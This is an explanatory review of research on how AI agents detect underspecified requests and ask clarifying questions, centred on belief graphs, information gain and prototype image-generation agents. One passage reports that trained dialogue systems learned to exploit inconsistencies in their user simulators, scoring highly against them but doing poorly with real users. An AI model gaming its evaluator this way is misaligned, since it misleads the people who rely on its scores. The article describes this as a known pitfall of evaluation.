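# Belief graphs and clarifying questions: how AI agents find and fill the gaps in a user's request

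## Underspecified requests and the ideas behind belief graphs

An underspecified request has a clear meaning but leaves out details needed to produce what the user wants. Given the prompt "Image of a rabbit near a cat", for example, an image generator will return a picture with both animals, but the user may have had a quite different picture in mind. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, list the details this prompt leaves open: the breed, size and colour of each animal, how close together they are, whether they face each other, whether the scene is a park or a home, the time of day, the visual style, and whether other animals or people are present.

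The group, at Google DeepMind, built prototype AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) that ask about such gaps. Each agent keeps a belief graph, in which a language model describes what the picture might contain and how likely each possibility is. The agent can use this graph to choose a clarifying question, which it asks to learn what the user wants.

Longer prompts can fill some of the gaps in a request, but not all of them. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) argues that any description of reasonable length omits much visual information. For example, "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a cutting tool without naming one, and "A man counting money in a car" doesn't specify what the banknotes look like or which side the steering wheel is on.

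### Missing details and double meanings

Unlike an underspecified request, an ambiguous one has two or more distinct readings. In "an elephant and a bird flying", the example behind the title of *Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), either both animals are flying or only the bird is. Hahn and colleagues distinguish their work from that study on this point. Asking about the elephant establishes which reading the user meant, whereas asking about the rabbit's colour fills in a missing detail of a request that has only one reading.

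Papers differ in how they use the terms "underspecification" and "ambiguity". Mehrabi and colleagues count underspecification as a kind of ambiguity. Their example is "doctor talking to a nurse", which does not give either person's gender. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead treats words with several possible meanings or referents as one type of underspecification. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for agents, uses a definition close to that of Hahn and colleagues but stricter. Under this definition, a request is underspecified only if an agent cannot solve it without obtaining the missing information. The request for a picture of the rabbit and the cat would not qualify, because an agent could draw the two without more information, though the picture might be the wrong one.

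The distinction matters in practice because missing details are harder to notice than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its wording, but nothing in the wording shows that a detail was left out. A model can fill in a missing value without telling the user and answer confidently, and in a long exchange an early assumption affects every later turn. An agent that looks only at the user's words will therefore miss most of what it should ask about, so it needs a way to represent things the user never mentioned.

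### Guessing, asking and producing several versions

An agent that finds a gap in a request can guess, ask, or produce several versions and let the user choose. Guessing puts no burden on the user until the result arrives. To measure the burden after that, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search for documents over many steps and write long reports from them, in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* They first collected two weeks of conversations between one such agent and three junior researchers, and looked at queries that a researcher had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer.

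Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in queries from three existing benchmarks and scored three agents' reports against the original queries. Scores fell significantly for most agents and benchmarks when queries lost their scope or exact terms, and usually fell less when they lost the user's preferences. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so the typical failure was a properly sourced report that answered a somewhat different question from the user's.

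The test's design accounts for part of that loss, because no agent could know a detail that the experimenters had deleted. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that a detail was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, those runs lost more quality than the runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents noticed were more serious. If so, the comparison is not evidence that stating an assumption does harm.

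Better detection alone would probably not stop models from guessing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models often identify an ambiguous question when told to judge it, yet overwhelmingly answer directly when asked one in ordinary use. The models asked even fewer clarifying questions when given retrieved documents. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that an image model is likely to fill the gaps in an incomplete prompt using correlations in its training data, so "a boss addressing workers" may well produce a man.

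Asking a clarifying question takes the user's time. *AM-Bench* (2026), which estimated how clarification would affect agents' results on incomplete tasks, suggests that it can either increase or reduce the agent's own work. When the gap was in the task's goal, clarification raised the estimated success rate by 15.3 percentage points. It also raised the use of tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure a model's work, by 17,800 when the goal information was missing rather than ambiguous. When the gap was in the context, success rose by 8.1 points and token use fell by 7,700 for ambiguous information and by 600 for missing information. When the gap was in the constraints, completion rose by only 1.2 points and compliance by 4.5. Token counts do not measure the user's patience, which is the scarcer resource in most research on clarifying questions.

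Producing several versions spares the user any questions and gives them a set of results to inspect instead. Hutchinson and colleagues call this "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out": asked for "a boss", the system shows many different people. They concede two difficulties, namely how to measure diversity in a socially appropriate way and which possibilities belong in the set at all. (They also describe a system that leaves the gap open in the picture itself, with a stick figure or a person facing away. That works for a face. It is hard to see how it would work for the choice between a park and a living room.)

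The approach suits ambiguity better than underspecification. Mehrabi and colleagues' benchmark has 1,200 prompts with 4,690 readings, about four per prompt, and a user can look through four pictures. Each missing detail, however, multiplies the number of possible pictures. If the rabbit's colour, the cat's colour, the setting and the style each have four likely values, there are already 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 pictures, but four questions, one about each detail, would narrow them to one.

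### World states and belief states

To choose those questions, the agent needs a record of what it knows and does not know. Hahn and colleagues took the format for this record from classical AI, which described the world in symbols. For example, one state of a toy block world might be written as: *a* is a block, *a* is red, *a* is on the table, *b* is a block, *b* is blue, *b* is on *a*. This description contains entities (the two blocks), attributes (red, blue) and relations (one thing on another). The rabbit and the cat can be described in the same way, and Hahn and colleagues treat image generation as taking a picture of an imaginary world described like this.

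A belief state represents uncertainty, which a world state cannot, by assigning a probability to each world that might be the real one. For example, it might assign 0.5 to block *a* being on the table and 0.5 to it not being there. The standard account is Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, which starts with a robot lost in an office building. The robot might be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it stored only the most likely location, it would lose its most useful information, which is that it cannot tell the two apart and should look for a landmark.

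An example from the same paper shows how a robot can learn about its position from not seeing its goal. Four squares lie in a row, and the goal is the third. The other three look identical, and the robot starts by giving each of them a probability of one third. It tries to step east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If the end of the row blocks its move, it stays where it is. If it does not see the goal after this step, the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it steps east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

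The general framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the true state of the world. It acts, receives an observation that depends on the hidden state, updates its belief state, and uses that belief state to choose its next action, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. The framework treats questions like any other action. Kaelbling and colleagues note that every action both changes the world and yields information. For example, stopping to ask may delay the robot's arrival, and walking on may reveal a dead end through a crash. The agent can therefore weigh the drawbacks of asking against the benefit of knowing in the same calculation.

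For a user's request, the hidden state is what the user wants, a question is an action, and the answer is an observation. If the user's wish stays the same throughout, the update takes a short form:

new belief in *s* ∝ P(answer | *s*, question) × old belief in *s*

Here *s* is one possible wish, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. A wish gains probability if it would have made the answer likely, and otherwise loses it.

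### Dialogue systems with hand-written slots

Researchers on spoken dialogue used this framework well before large language models. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews systems that gave tourist information, bus times and the like by voice. The developers defined in advance what a user could want, as a set of slots with permitted values. A tourist guide might have one slot for the type of venue (hotel, restaurant, bar), one for the kind of food and one for the part of town. The system kept probabilities over the values and revised them after each utterance.

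It dealt mainly with mishearing. Speech recognisers of the time got 15 to 30% of words wrong in many real settings. A belief state let evidence build up over several turns, so the system would eventually accept "Chinese" if the user repeated it often enough. A belief graph tracks uncertainty about what the user never said, but it does so in much the same way. Both approaches also have to weigh the benefit of asking a question against the extra turn it takes. One tourist system in the review learned from a reward of 20 points for a successful dialogue minus the number of turns, so every question lowered the reward.

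Exact calculation was infeasible even in these narrow domains, because a moderately sized system could have more than 10¹⁰ states. Designers therefore treated slots as nearly independent. In the tourist example, the food and the area each depended on the type of venue but not on each other, even though restaurants cluster in the centre of town.

### Entropy and expected information gain

To compare questions, an agent needs a number for how uncertain it is. The usual choice is entropy, which is zero when one value is certain and highest when all values are equally likely:

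H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values x, p(x) is the probability of each, and the unit is the bit. Suppose the rabbit is equally likely to be white, black, brown or grey. Each colour has probability 1/4 and log₂(1/4) is −2, so the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. If only two colours are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, so there is much less left to learn about the colour.

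The expected information gain of a question is the average drop in entropy that its answer would bring:

EIG(q) = H(before) − Σ P(a | q) × H(after answer a)

If a rabbit is equally likely to be any of four colours, asking "What colour is the rabbit?" removes all the uncertainty and gains 2 bits. Asking "Is the rabbit white?" interrupts the user just as much but gains less. A quarter of the time the answer is yes and the colour is known; otherwise three colours remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits.

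Hahn and colleagues say the ideal rule is to choose the action with the largest information gain, but they consider this hard to compute directly and use approximations. Information gain also doesn't measure how much the answer matters, so a question about the grass scores as high as one about the rabbit if both are equally uncertain. Some researchers therefore prefer the value of information, which is the average improvement in the final result.

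### Simulated users

Most experiments on clarifying questions use a simulated user instead of a person. A simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that has a goal hidden from the agent and answers the agent's questions. In the experiments of Hahn and colleagues, the goal is an image, and the simulated user answers from a detailed description of it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can score the result against it and compare several agents on the same goal. Researchers also use simulated users because training can require many conversations. Young and colleagues report that training a dialogue system took on the order of 100,000 conversations, far more than any pool of volunteers would supply.

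Their review also warns that results depended heavily on the simulator. A system that learned from one became very good at exploiting its inconsistencies, so it could score very highly against that simulator and then perform poorly with the public. The review recommended training on one simulator and testing on another. Simulators built on language models are less crude in some ways, but a simulated user with a full description of the target can answer almost any question, whereas real users, as Wen and colleagues point out, may not yet have a clear idea of what they need.

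### What language models changed

The older systems could ask only about slots that someone had written for them, so every new domain needed a new list. Language models removed the need to write these lists by hand. In Hahn and colleagues' design, the model reads the prompt and proposes the entities, attributes and relations, along with probabilities and a score for how much each one matters. The same program can therefore handle a prompt about a rabbit near a cat and another about a breakfast table.

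Other designs don't use slots. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) has a model generate several answers to the same question and treats them as the belief state. If the answers fall into distinct but plausible groups, the model asks the user which they meant. Otherwise, it answers or declines to answer.

Young and colleagues describe systems that computed their probabilities, at least approximately, by applying a fixed rule to an explicit model of how users behave. The newer designs do not derive their probabilities this way. In a belief graph, a language model writes down an estimate of the probability that the rabbit is white.

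## How a belief graph is built and updated

In Hahn and colleagues' design, a language model writes the belief graph from the user's prompt and writes it again after every answer.

### What the graph contains

Explicit entities are the ones the prompt mentions. Implicit entities are ones it only suggests. A scene with pets, for instance, may include their owner. Background entities describe the picture as a whole and include the weather, the location, the time of day, the image style and the camera angle. Treating even a camera angle as an entity lets the agent ask about it just as it would ask about a rabbit.

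Every entity has a name, a short description, a probability and an importance score. The probability is the language model's estimate of how likely the entity is to be in the picture. The importance score, also between 0 and 1, measures how much it matters to ask about the entity. The table gives these numbers for seven of the nine entities in an example that Hahn and colleagues wrote for the language model to imitate. The example's prompt is for a picture of a lionhead rabbit running on grass in sunshine, with no trees in the background.

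| Entity | Type | Probability of appearing | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | explicit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sun | explicit | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Sunlight | explicit | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Tree | explicit | 0 | 0 |
| Camera angle | background | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Background colour | background | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Image style | background | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sun has a probability of only 0.3, presumably because sunshine can fall on a rabbit without the sun being in the frame. The importance score measures how much the agent needs to ask about something. The rabbit scores half as high as the image style, even though it is the subject of the picture, because the prompt already describes the rabbit but not the style.

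Each entity also has a list of attributes, each with its own importance score and a set of possible values whose probabilities add up to 1. In the same set of examples, a rabbit's breed has ten possible values, from Dutch (0.20) and Mini Lop (0.15) down to Californian (0.02).

A relation works like an attribute that belongs to two entities. It contains the names of both entities, an importance score, and probabilities for the possible links, such as "above", "behind" or "left of". Another field records whether the relation runs in both directions. Relations can also be non-spatial, such as a dog wearing a coat.

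### The three parsers

Three parsers build the graph. Each is a language model (Gemini 1.5 in the experiments) given written instructions and a few worked examples. The entity parser runs first and reads only the prompt. The attribute parser then processes one entity at a time. It is also given the names of the other entities, so that it does not list the grass as an attribute of the rabbit. The relation parser receives the whole list of entities and returns the pairs that are related.

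The instructions contain rules for every number. An entity that the prompt rules out gets a probability of 0 and an importance score of 0, and one that the prompt clearly includes gets a probability of 1. If the prompt leaves this open, the model should choose a probability in between that fits the context. Importance should be higher for the main subject and anything that affects the layout, and lower for implicit entities and anything the prompt already specifies.

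The instructions require the parser to list at least five realistic values for each attribute, unless the user has already given the value. In that case, it should return only that value, with a probability of 1. It should also use general knowledge, such as giving white a very high probability if a dog is a Samoyed. An attribute that affects other attributes should get a higher importance score, so breed should rank above colour and size. A relation scores highest when both entities matter, the link between them is unclear, and the layout depends on it.

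Some of the worked examples break these rules. In one, the user has asked for a white rabbit, but the rabbit's colour still has an importance score of 0.9. In another, the rabbit is sitting on the grass, but "above" has a probability of 0.8 instead of 1. The rabbit's age has three possible values where the rules require five. Language models imitate examples as well as follow instructions, so these errors could carry over into the graphs they write.

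The procedure saves the user effort but requires more computation. For the nine entities in the lionhead example, a full parse takes one call to the language model for the entities, nine for their attributes and one for the relations. Processing an answer takes two more, so each question requires 13 calls before the agent chooses the next question or draws anything.

### From an answer to a new graph

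Suppose the agent asks what colour the rabbit is, and the user says white. The language model first turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "the rabbit in the image is white". A second call merges this statement into the existing prompt. For this step, the model is instructed to keep everything in the old prompt, add only the new information, and mention anything the user has said should be absent. The three parsers then generate a new graph from the merged prompt.

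Unlike a classical belief update, the new parse doesn't use the old probabilities. Only information written in the merged prompt carries over. This makes the method flexible enough to add new entities. If the user answers "white, with a red bow tie", the next parse can add the bow tie as an entity with its own attributes.

It also means that an attribute the user has already settled may come back as uncertain or disappear from the graph. Hahn and colleagues ran Gemini at its default temperature, which leaves some randomness in the output, so two parses of the same prompt can differ.

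Hahn and colleagues therefore added two corrections to the heuristic-score agent (Ag1), which chooses questions by applying a formula to the graph, without using the dialogue. If the user has already answered a question about an item, the agent makes that answer the only value, with probability 1, and sets the importance score to 0. If an item from the dialogue is missing from the new graph, the agent adds it back. The belief-prompted agent (Ag2) does not need these corrections, because its language model receives the dialogue along with the graph and instructions not to repeat questions.

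The next table applies these steps to a graph that Hahn and colleagues give for a picture of a dog chasing a rabbit. They show the graph only before the user has answered any questions, so the last column illustrates what their rules for Ag1 imply once the user has asked for a white rabbit.

| Item | Before the answer | After the answer "white" |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit: colour | brown 0.25, white 0.25, grey 0.20, black 0.15, others; importance 0.9 | white 1.0; importance 0 |
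| Rabbit: breed | Dutch 0.20, Mini Lop 0.15, Netherland Dwarf 0.15, others; importance 0.3 | fresh estimate |
| Rabbit: expression | scared 0.8, determined 0.1, playful 0.1; importance 0.5 | fresh estimate |
| Dog: breed | Labrador, golden retriever and German shepherd 0.15 each, others; importance 0.8 | fresh estimate |
| Dog: hat | baseball cap, bowler and top hat 0.2 each, others; importance 0.5 | fresh estimate, if the parser lists it again |
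| Dog and rabbit | chasing 1.0; importance 0.9 | chasing 1.0; fresh importance score |

The entropy of the rabbit's colour falls from at least 2.29 bits to zero. Everything else can still change, including items the answer did not concern. Nothing prevents the dog's hat from changing, because the second correction restores only items that have come up in the dialogue.

The model also applies its instructions loosely in the printed graph. The dog's breed ranks above its coat colour, as the rules require, but the rabbit's breed has an importance score of 0.3 against 0.9 for its colour. The dog is "wearing" its coat, yet the values for the coat's style include "fluffy", "shaggy" and "wavy", which describe fur. The model seems to have confused coat as clothing with coat as fur, and the format has no check that would catch this.

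To make its corrections, Ag1 has to recognise items from an old graph in a new one. If one parse lists the rabbit's "colour" and the next its "fur colour", an agent that compares names would treat the second as a new gap and ask again. Human raters' most common complaint about Ag1's questions was that they brought in no new information, so repetition did remain a problem in some form.

### Editing the graph directly

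Users can also adjust the graph directly instead of waiting for a question. Hahn and colleagues sketch an interface, which they call crude and intentionally simple, with a prompt box, a space for the pictures and two tabs. One tab holds the clarifying questions, each with the most probable values as options and a field for typing another answer.

The other tab shows the graph. Explicit entities have solid outlines, and implicit ones have dotted outlines. A mug that stands on a table appears inside the table's boundary. Below the graph, each entity has a card where the user can confirm or remove it and change any attribute from a drop-down list. The list starts with the most probable value and gives a percentage for each. A second view lets the user edit relations in the same way, such as moving the mug from "on" the table to "under" it. The user then asks for new pictures, which the system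 makes from the updated prompt.

Editing changes what the user has to do. A question demands attention to one detail that the agent has chosen, whereas the graph lets the user correct five details at once and ignore the rest, but only after reading through it. For a scene with nine entities and several attributes each, that is a good deal of reading. (The people who rated the idea in a survey saw pictures of the interface and did not have to work with it.)

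### How far to trust the probabilities

The interface shows the user a percentage for each value, and Ag1 uses these percentages in its calculations. The attribute parser's instructions define each one as the probability that the user wants that value, not how often the image model produces it. For example, a graph might give white rabbits a probability of 0.25 while the image model draws white ones nine times out of ten.

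Hahn and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They intend the graph to match the pictures that the whole agent would produce, since the agent can write a detailed prompt from its own beliefs. The two would match only if the agent drew values from the graph and put them in the prompt. But the merging instructions forbid adding anything the user has not said, so the image model fills the remaining gaps, and the user cannot tell from the graph how it will fill them.

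The graph's probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, users want a value about a quarter of the time when the graph gives it 0.25. Hahn and colleagues score their graphs against the details of a target image, but that score depends on both calibration and how much the agent has learned from the answers. More direct evidence about calibration comes from other tasks in which language models write down probabilities.

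The closest of these tasks is in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked nine open-weight models to list what people might choose and give each option a probability, mainly for which of 300 American airports a traveller would fly to. When they asked the same model a question repeatedly, the leading choices settled quickly but the unlikely ones kept changing. Different models disagreed strongly. For 20 traveller profiles, two large versions of Meta's Llama model named the same most likely destination only 30% of the time, and the smallest version agreed with them even less.

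If belief graphs behave the same way, the leading values should mostly stay the same from one parse to the next, but swapping the language model could change what the agent believes and therefore what it asks. Hahn and colleagues present easy swapping as an advantage of their modular design. Huang and colleagues showed that the models cannot all be right, but they did not compare their lists with real people's choices, so they could not show which model is closest.

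Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgments of likelihood with people's in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. They collected 210 short inferences, such as from a drought to crops dying, and had 25 to 30 people rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 100. Eight reasoning models then rated each one 30 times. The models agreed with people about what was very likely or very unlikely, but they rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, while people often did. A second group of people reproduced the first group's middle ratings.

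Overconfidence is the more damaging error for an agent that decides what to ask. The rabbit's expression has probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.92 bits. If the model had assigned 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.16 bits. A question about the expression would lose more than four-fifths of its apparent value, and the agent would probably keep "scared" without asking.

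The format of a belief graph may reduce this problem. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 model configurations, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs of statements where a new sentence made a conclusion more or less likely. When asked for a single probability, models often gave one at the very end of the scale. All 15 configurations did so less often, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points, when asked for five weighted estimates. A belief graph also requires several weighted candidates, but these are rival colours or breeds rather than estimates of one probability, so the benefit may not fully transfer.

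The same experiment offers some support for parsing the prompt from scratch. In every configuration, the new sentence moved the stated probabilities in the right direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. In 13 of the 15 configurations, the movement was larger when the prompt presented the sentence as something learned than when it began "Someone said that". The merging step writes answers as plain facts about the picture, which is the better wording on this evidence. Jhang had no correct size to compare these movements with, so they could be too large or too small.

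Instead of using stated probabilities, an agent could ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. This takes more model calls, and the results are mixed. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini did poorly with stated probabilities and better with counted ones, while the newer GPT-5.4-nano did about equally well with both but was more overconfident with counted ones. A third source is the model's internal probability for each word. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated in its internal probabilities and badly calibrated in its stated ones, or the reverse. Meister and colleagues (2025), whose work Jhang reviews, found that the distributions a model wrote out were closer to the truth than its internal ones, at least for opinions in a population.

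The numbers are probably still good enough to separate a nearly settled detail from a very uncertain one, which is almost all the agent needs to rank its questions. But the percentages on the user's screen look more precise than the evidence justifies.

### Links between details, and differences between users

The graph stores a separate list of probabilities for each attribute and doesn't record how the attributes depend on each other. Suppose a dog is equally likely to be a white Samoyed or a black Labrador. The graph would give each breed and each colour a probability of 0.5. If the two lists are treated as independent, they describe four equally likely dogs, including a black Samoyed, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Only two of those dogs are possible, so the real uncertainty is 1 bit, and asking about the breed would also settle the colour.

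The design makes up for this in two ways. First, attributes that affect others get a higher importance score, so the agent tends to ask about breed first. Second, once the merged prompt mentions a Samoyed, the next parse should make the dog white. Both rely on the language model to connect breed with color. Hahn and colleagues assume full independence only when they score a graph against the target image, where they add up the log probabilities of all the items.

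An agent can track the connections exactly if it keeps a list of complete possibilities. In one test in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026), an agent had to find a person among 200, each with five attributes. One question cut the candidates from 12 to 5. The agent then tried one of the five, who was the wrong person. That also ruled out another candidate with the same hidden attribute, leaving three without a further question. Listing 200 people is easy, but an agent can't list every possible picture because the details can combine in far too many ways.

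Another simplification is that importance scores don't depend on who wrote the prompt. The parsers' only input is the prompt, so the same words get the same scores, apart from random variation. But a dog breeder may care mostly about the breed, and an illustrator of children's books about the rabbit's expression. The probabilities have the same limitation. Hahn and colleagues remark that someone in Holland might picture a rabbit with lop ears and someone in New England a cottontail with straight ones.

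Giving the parser some facts about the user might help, but it could equally lead the model to stereotypes. The lists that Huang and colleagues collected changed when the prompt gave a traveller's age or education, but the researchers could not tell whether the changes were accurate. Letting users edit the graph is safer, because they can go straight to the attribute they care about, whatever score the model gave it.

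### Attributes the model never lists

That remedy fails when the attribute is missing from the graph. Ag1 can ask only about items in its graph, and a missing item adds nothing to its measured uncertainty. The graph for the dog and the rabbit may show little uncertainty even though nobody has considered whether the picture should leave empty space for a title.

*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, makes this objection to proactive agents in general. It argues that such systems treat ignorance only as uncertainty about variables they already represent. When the list of variables is incomplete, low uncertainty shows only that the agent is confident within a poor description of the task. In the slides for the paper, Kaur and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot use clarification to fill a gap it does not represent.

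Kaur and colleagues' argument depends on who is unaware of each gap. Some gaps are known unknowns, as when the agent has listed the rabbit's colour as an attribute but doesn't know what it is. Others are "unknown knowns", which the user could supply but has not put into words. Unknown unknowns are considerations that neither the user nor the agent has thought of. Kaur and colleagues say that systems that ask clarifying questions draw out unknown knowns but only partly address unknown unknowns.

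Hahn and colleagues' design addresses this in a few ways. The entity parser's prompt explicitly tells it to look for things the user's prompt does not mention. Ag1's questions end by inviting the user to give a value outside the options. Ag2's instructions allow questions that don't come from the graph, so it can ask something as broad as what else should be in the scene. The user's reply goes into the merged prompt, and the next parse can turn it into new entities and attributes.

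A free-text field under a question about colour lets the user enter a colour the model did not list, but it does not prompt them to think of the space for a title. An open question can bring that up if the user already has it in mind; otherwise, the agent has to suggest it. Hahn and colleagues note that users without a fixed image in mind can get ideas from the graph and the questions. This is plausible, but the ideas can come only from what the language model has listed.

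A longer list would catch more, but Kaur and colleagues warn that an agent that raises every speculative possibility may overwhelm the user or steer the work somewhere unhelpful. They offer principles for restraint but no experiment, so the paper does not establish how often a missing attribute spoils a result. In image generation, a missing attribute is usually easy to fix, because the user can see what is wrong with the picture and ask again. A user who receives a long report or finished software may take much longer to discover what the agent never considered.

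## How the agent turns uncertainty into a question

Hahn and colleagues define the agent's task formally. The user has an intent that the agent cannot see, and the agent should produce a picture that matches it as closely as possible in as few turns as possible. These goals conflict because most answers improve the match, but every question takes a turn. The tourist-information system weighed the two goals against each other by subtracting one point of reward per turn. The image agents have no such weighting, and instead try to learn as much as they can from each question and keep asking up to a fixed maximum number of turns.

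### The ideal rule and its cost

Hahn and colleagues do not apply the ideal rule, which is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, because they consider it too hard to compute directly. One difficulty is the number of possible questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses questions by information gain in guessing games and film recommendation. Searching every possible question would take too much computation, so a language model proposes a shortlist and the system scores only those.

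Scoring even a shortlist of questions with a belief graph takes many calls to the language model. To find out how an answer would change the graph, the agent has to write the new graph, which takes 13 calls for a scene with nine entities. Trying out 20 questions with five possible answers each would take 20 × 5 × 13 = 1,300 calls before the user saw the first question.

Choudhury and colleagues avoid rebuilding their beliefs for every imagined answer. They measure uncertainty about the answer instead of uncertainty about the goal, which gives the same result:

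EIG(q) = H(answer) − average H(answer, once the goal is known)

H(answer) measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the other term measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew exactly what the user wanted. The system samples possible goals, has the language model predict the answer under each one, and calculates both terms from those predictions.

They illustrate the formula with a game in which the agent guesses a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Only 0.17 bits would remain if the agent knew who the person was, so the agent gains 0.80 bits by asking. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" has a similar entropy, 0.89 bits, but the agent gains only 0.01 bits by asking, because knowing who the person is hardly helps to predict the answer.

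Other researchers do the main calculation during training, so that the finished agent doesn't have to. *CLAIM* (2026) simulates a user's answer to each candidate question, measures how much the answer reduces the variation among several language models' replies to the original request, and uses the best questions as training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also treats direct optimisation as intractable in interactive settings. It trains a question-writing model by rewarding exchanges that raise the probability the model gives to the user's true goal. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), Li, Chang and Garcia trained a small language model to imitate a program that calculates information gain, since running such a calculation around the model multiplies the computation needed for every turn. Hahn and colleagues' agents need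 no training and produce their questions using prompts and, in one agent, a formula.

### Four principles for a good question

Hahn and colleagues set out four principles for clarifying questions. The agent should not ask about anything that the prompt or an earlier answer has settled. Its questions should also reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, be relevant to the request, and be easy to answer.

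Information gain already accounts for redundant questions. If the user has said that the rabbit is white, the answer to a question about its colour is certain, so the expected gain is zero. It is still worth telling an agent that doesn't calculate the gain to avoid redundant questions, because a language model can easily ask the same thing twice in different words.

The agent must consider separately whether a question is relevant and how easy it is to answer, because information gain measures neither. For instance, asking the user to describe the whole background in detail could provide a lot of information, but the user would have to write most of the prompt again.

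*Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly concludes that effective clarification in software engineering depends on task relevance (whether the information affects success) and user answerability (whether the user can realistically supply it). Answerable questions were grounded in evidence, specific, narrow in scope and actionable. Answerability is a stricter test than ease. A user can invent a preference for the rabbit's colour on the spot, but a user who doesn't know which version of a library the software needs can't give a useful answer.

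The principles can also conflict. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of interviews by conversational agents that found trade-offs between the relevance of a question, the richness of the answer and the effort of responding. An agent therefore has to decide how much effort a richer answer is worth. One of the three prototypes uses fixed arithmetic to rank the details it could ask about, and the other two leave the judgment to a language model.

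### The three agents

The table compares the agents. The sample questions are illustrations, written for the prompt about a dog chasing a rabbit.

| Agent | What it reads to choose a question | How it chooses | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic-score agent (Ag1) | belief graph | a formula picks one item, and a language model words the question | What colour is the rabbit: brown, white, grey, black, or another colour? |
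| Belief-prompted agent (Ag2) | belief graph and dialogue | a language model writes the question | Apart from the dog and the rabbit, what else should be in the scene? |
| Principle-prompted agent (Ag3) | dialogue and written principles | a language model writes the question | Where does the chase take place: in a field, a forest or a garden? |

Ag1 is the easiest to inspect. If it asks about the rabbit's colour, a developer can look up the numbers that ranked colour first and change them. But it considers one item at a time, so it cannot take into account that a single question about the setting would also settle the ground, the plants and the light.

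Ag2 can make such connections because its language model reads the whole graph together with the conversation. It can also ask about something that isn't in the graph. But it might not choose the most valuable question, because the model reads the probabilities without calculating anything from them.

Choudhury and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. They gave a language model the same candidate questions that their full system scored and told it to pick the most informative one. GPT-4o guessed the celebrity in 50% of games this way, compared with 86% when the system calculated the information gain and 45% when the model simply wrote its own questions. For animals, the figures were 70%, 93% and 45%. Language models can evidently make some use of a list of options, but calculating the information gain works much better. It is less clear how far this applies to Ag2, because a question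 about a picture has no single correct target to narrow down to, and Ag2 also writes its own questions.

Ag3 chooses its questions without using the graph, so any representation of what is uncertain stays inside the language model. If the user doesn't need to see a graph, Ag3 takes the least compute of the three agents to run. It is also a useful comparison, because if its questions were as good as the other agents', the graph's main value would be that the user can read and edit it. Hahn and colleagues compared all three agents in experiments with simulated users.

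None of the agents learns from whether its questions helped. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hahn and colleagues use heuristics and prompts to specify how their agents ask questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues instead train an image assistant to ask them. They remove details from a full description of a picture, let the assistant question a simulated user, and reward it for the share of the missing details it recovers.

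### The formula behind Ag1

Ag1 gives every attribute in the graph a score and asks about the attribute or relation with the highest one:

score = importance of the entity × importance of the attribute × probability that the entity appears × entropy of the attribute

A relation gets a corresponding score, which uses the relation's own importance and the entropy of its possible links.

As an example, the next table scores the items in the graph for the dog and the rabbit. It assumes that every entity has an importance and a probability of 1, so each score is just importance times entropy. For two items, the graph groups some of the probability as "others", so the table gives the lowest entropy they could have.

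| Item | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Importance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit's colour | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, others | at least 2.29 | 0.9 | at least 2.06 |
| Coat style | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.17 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
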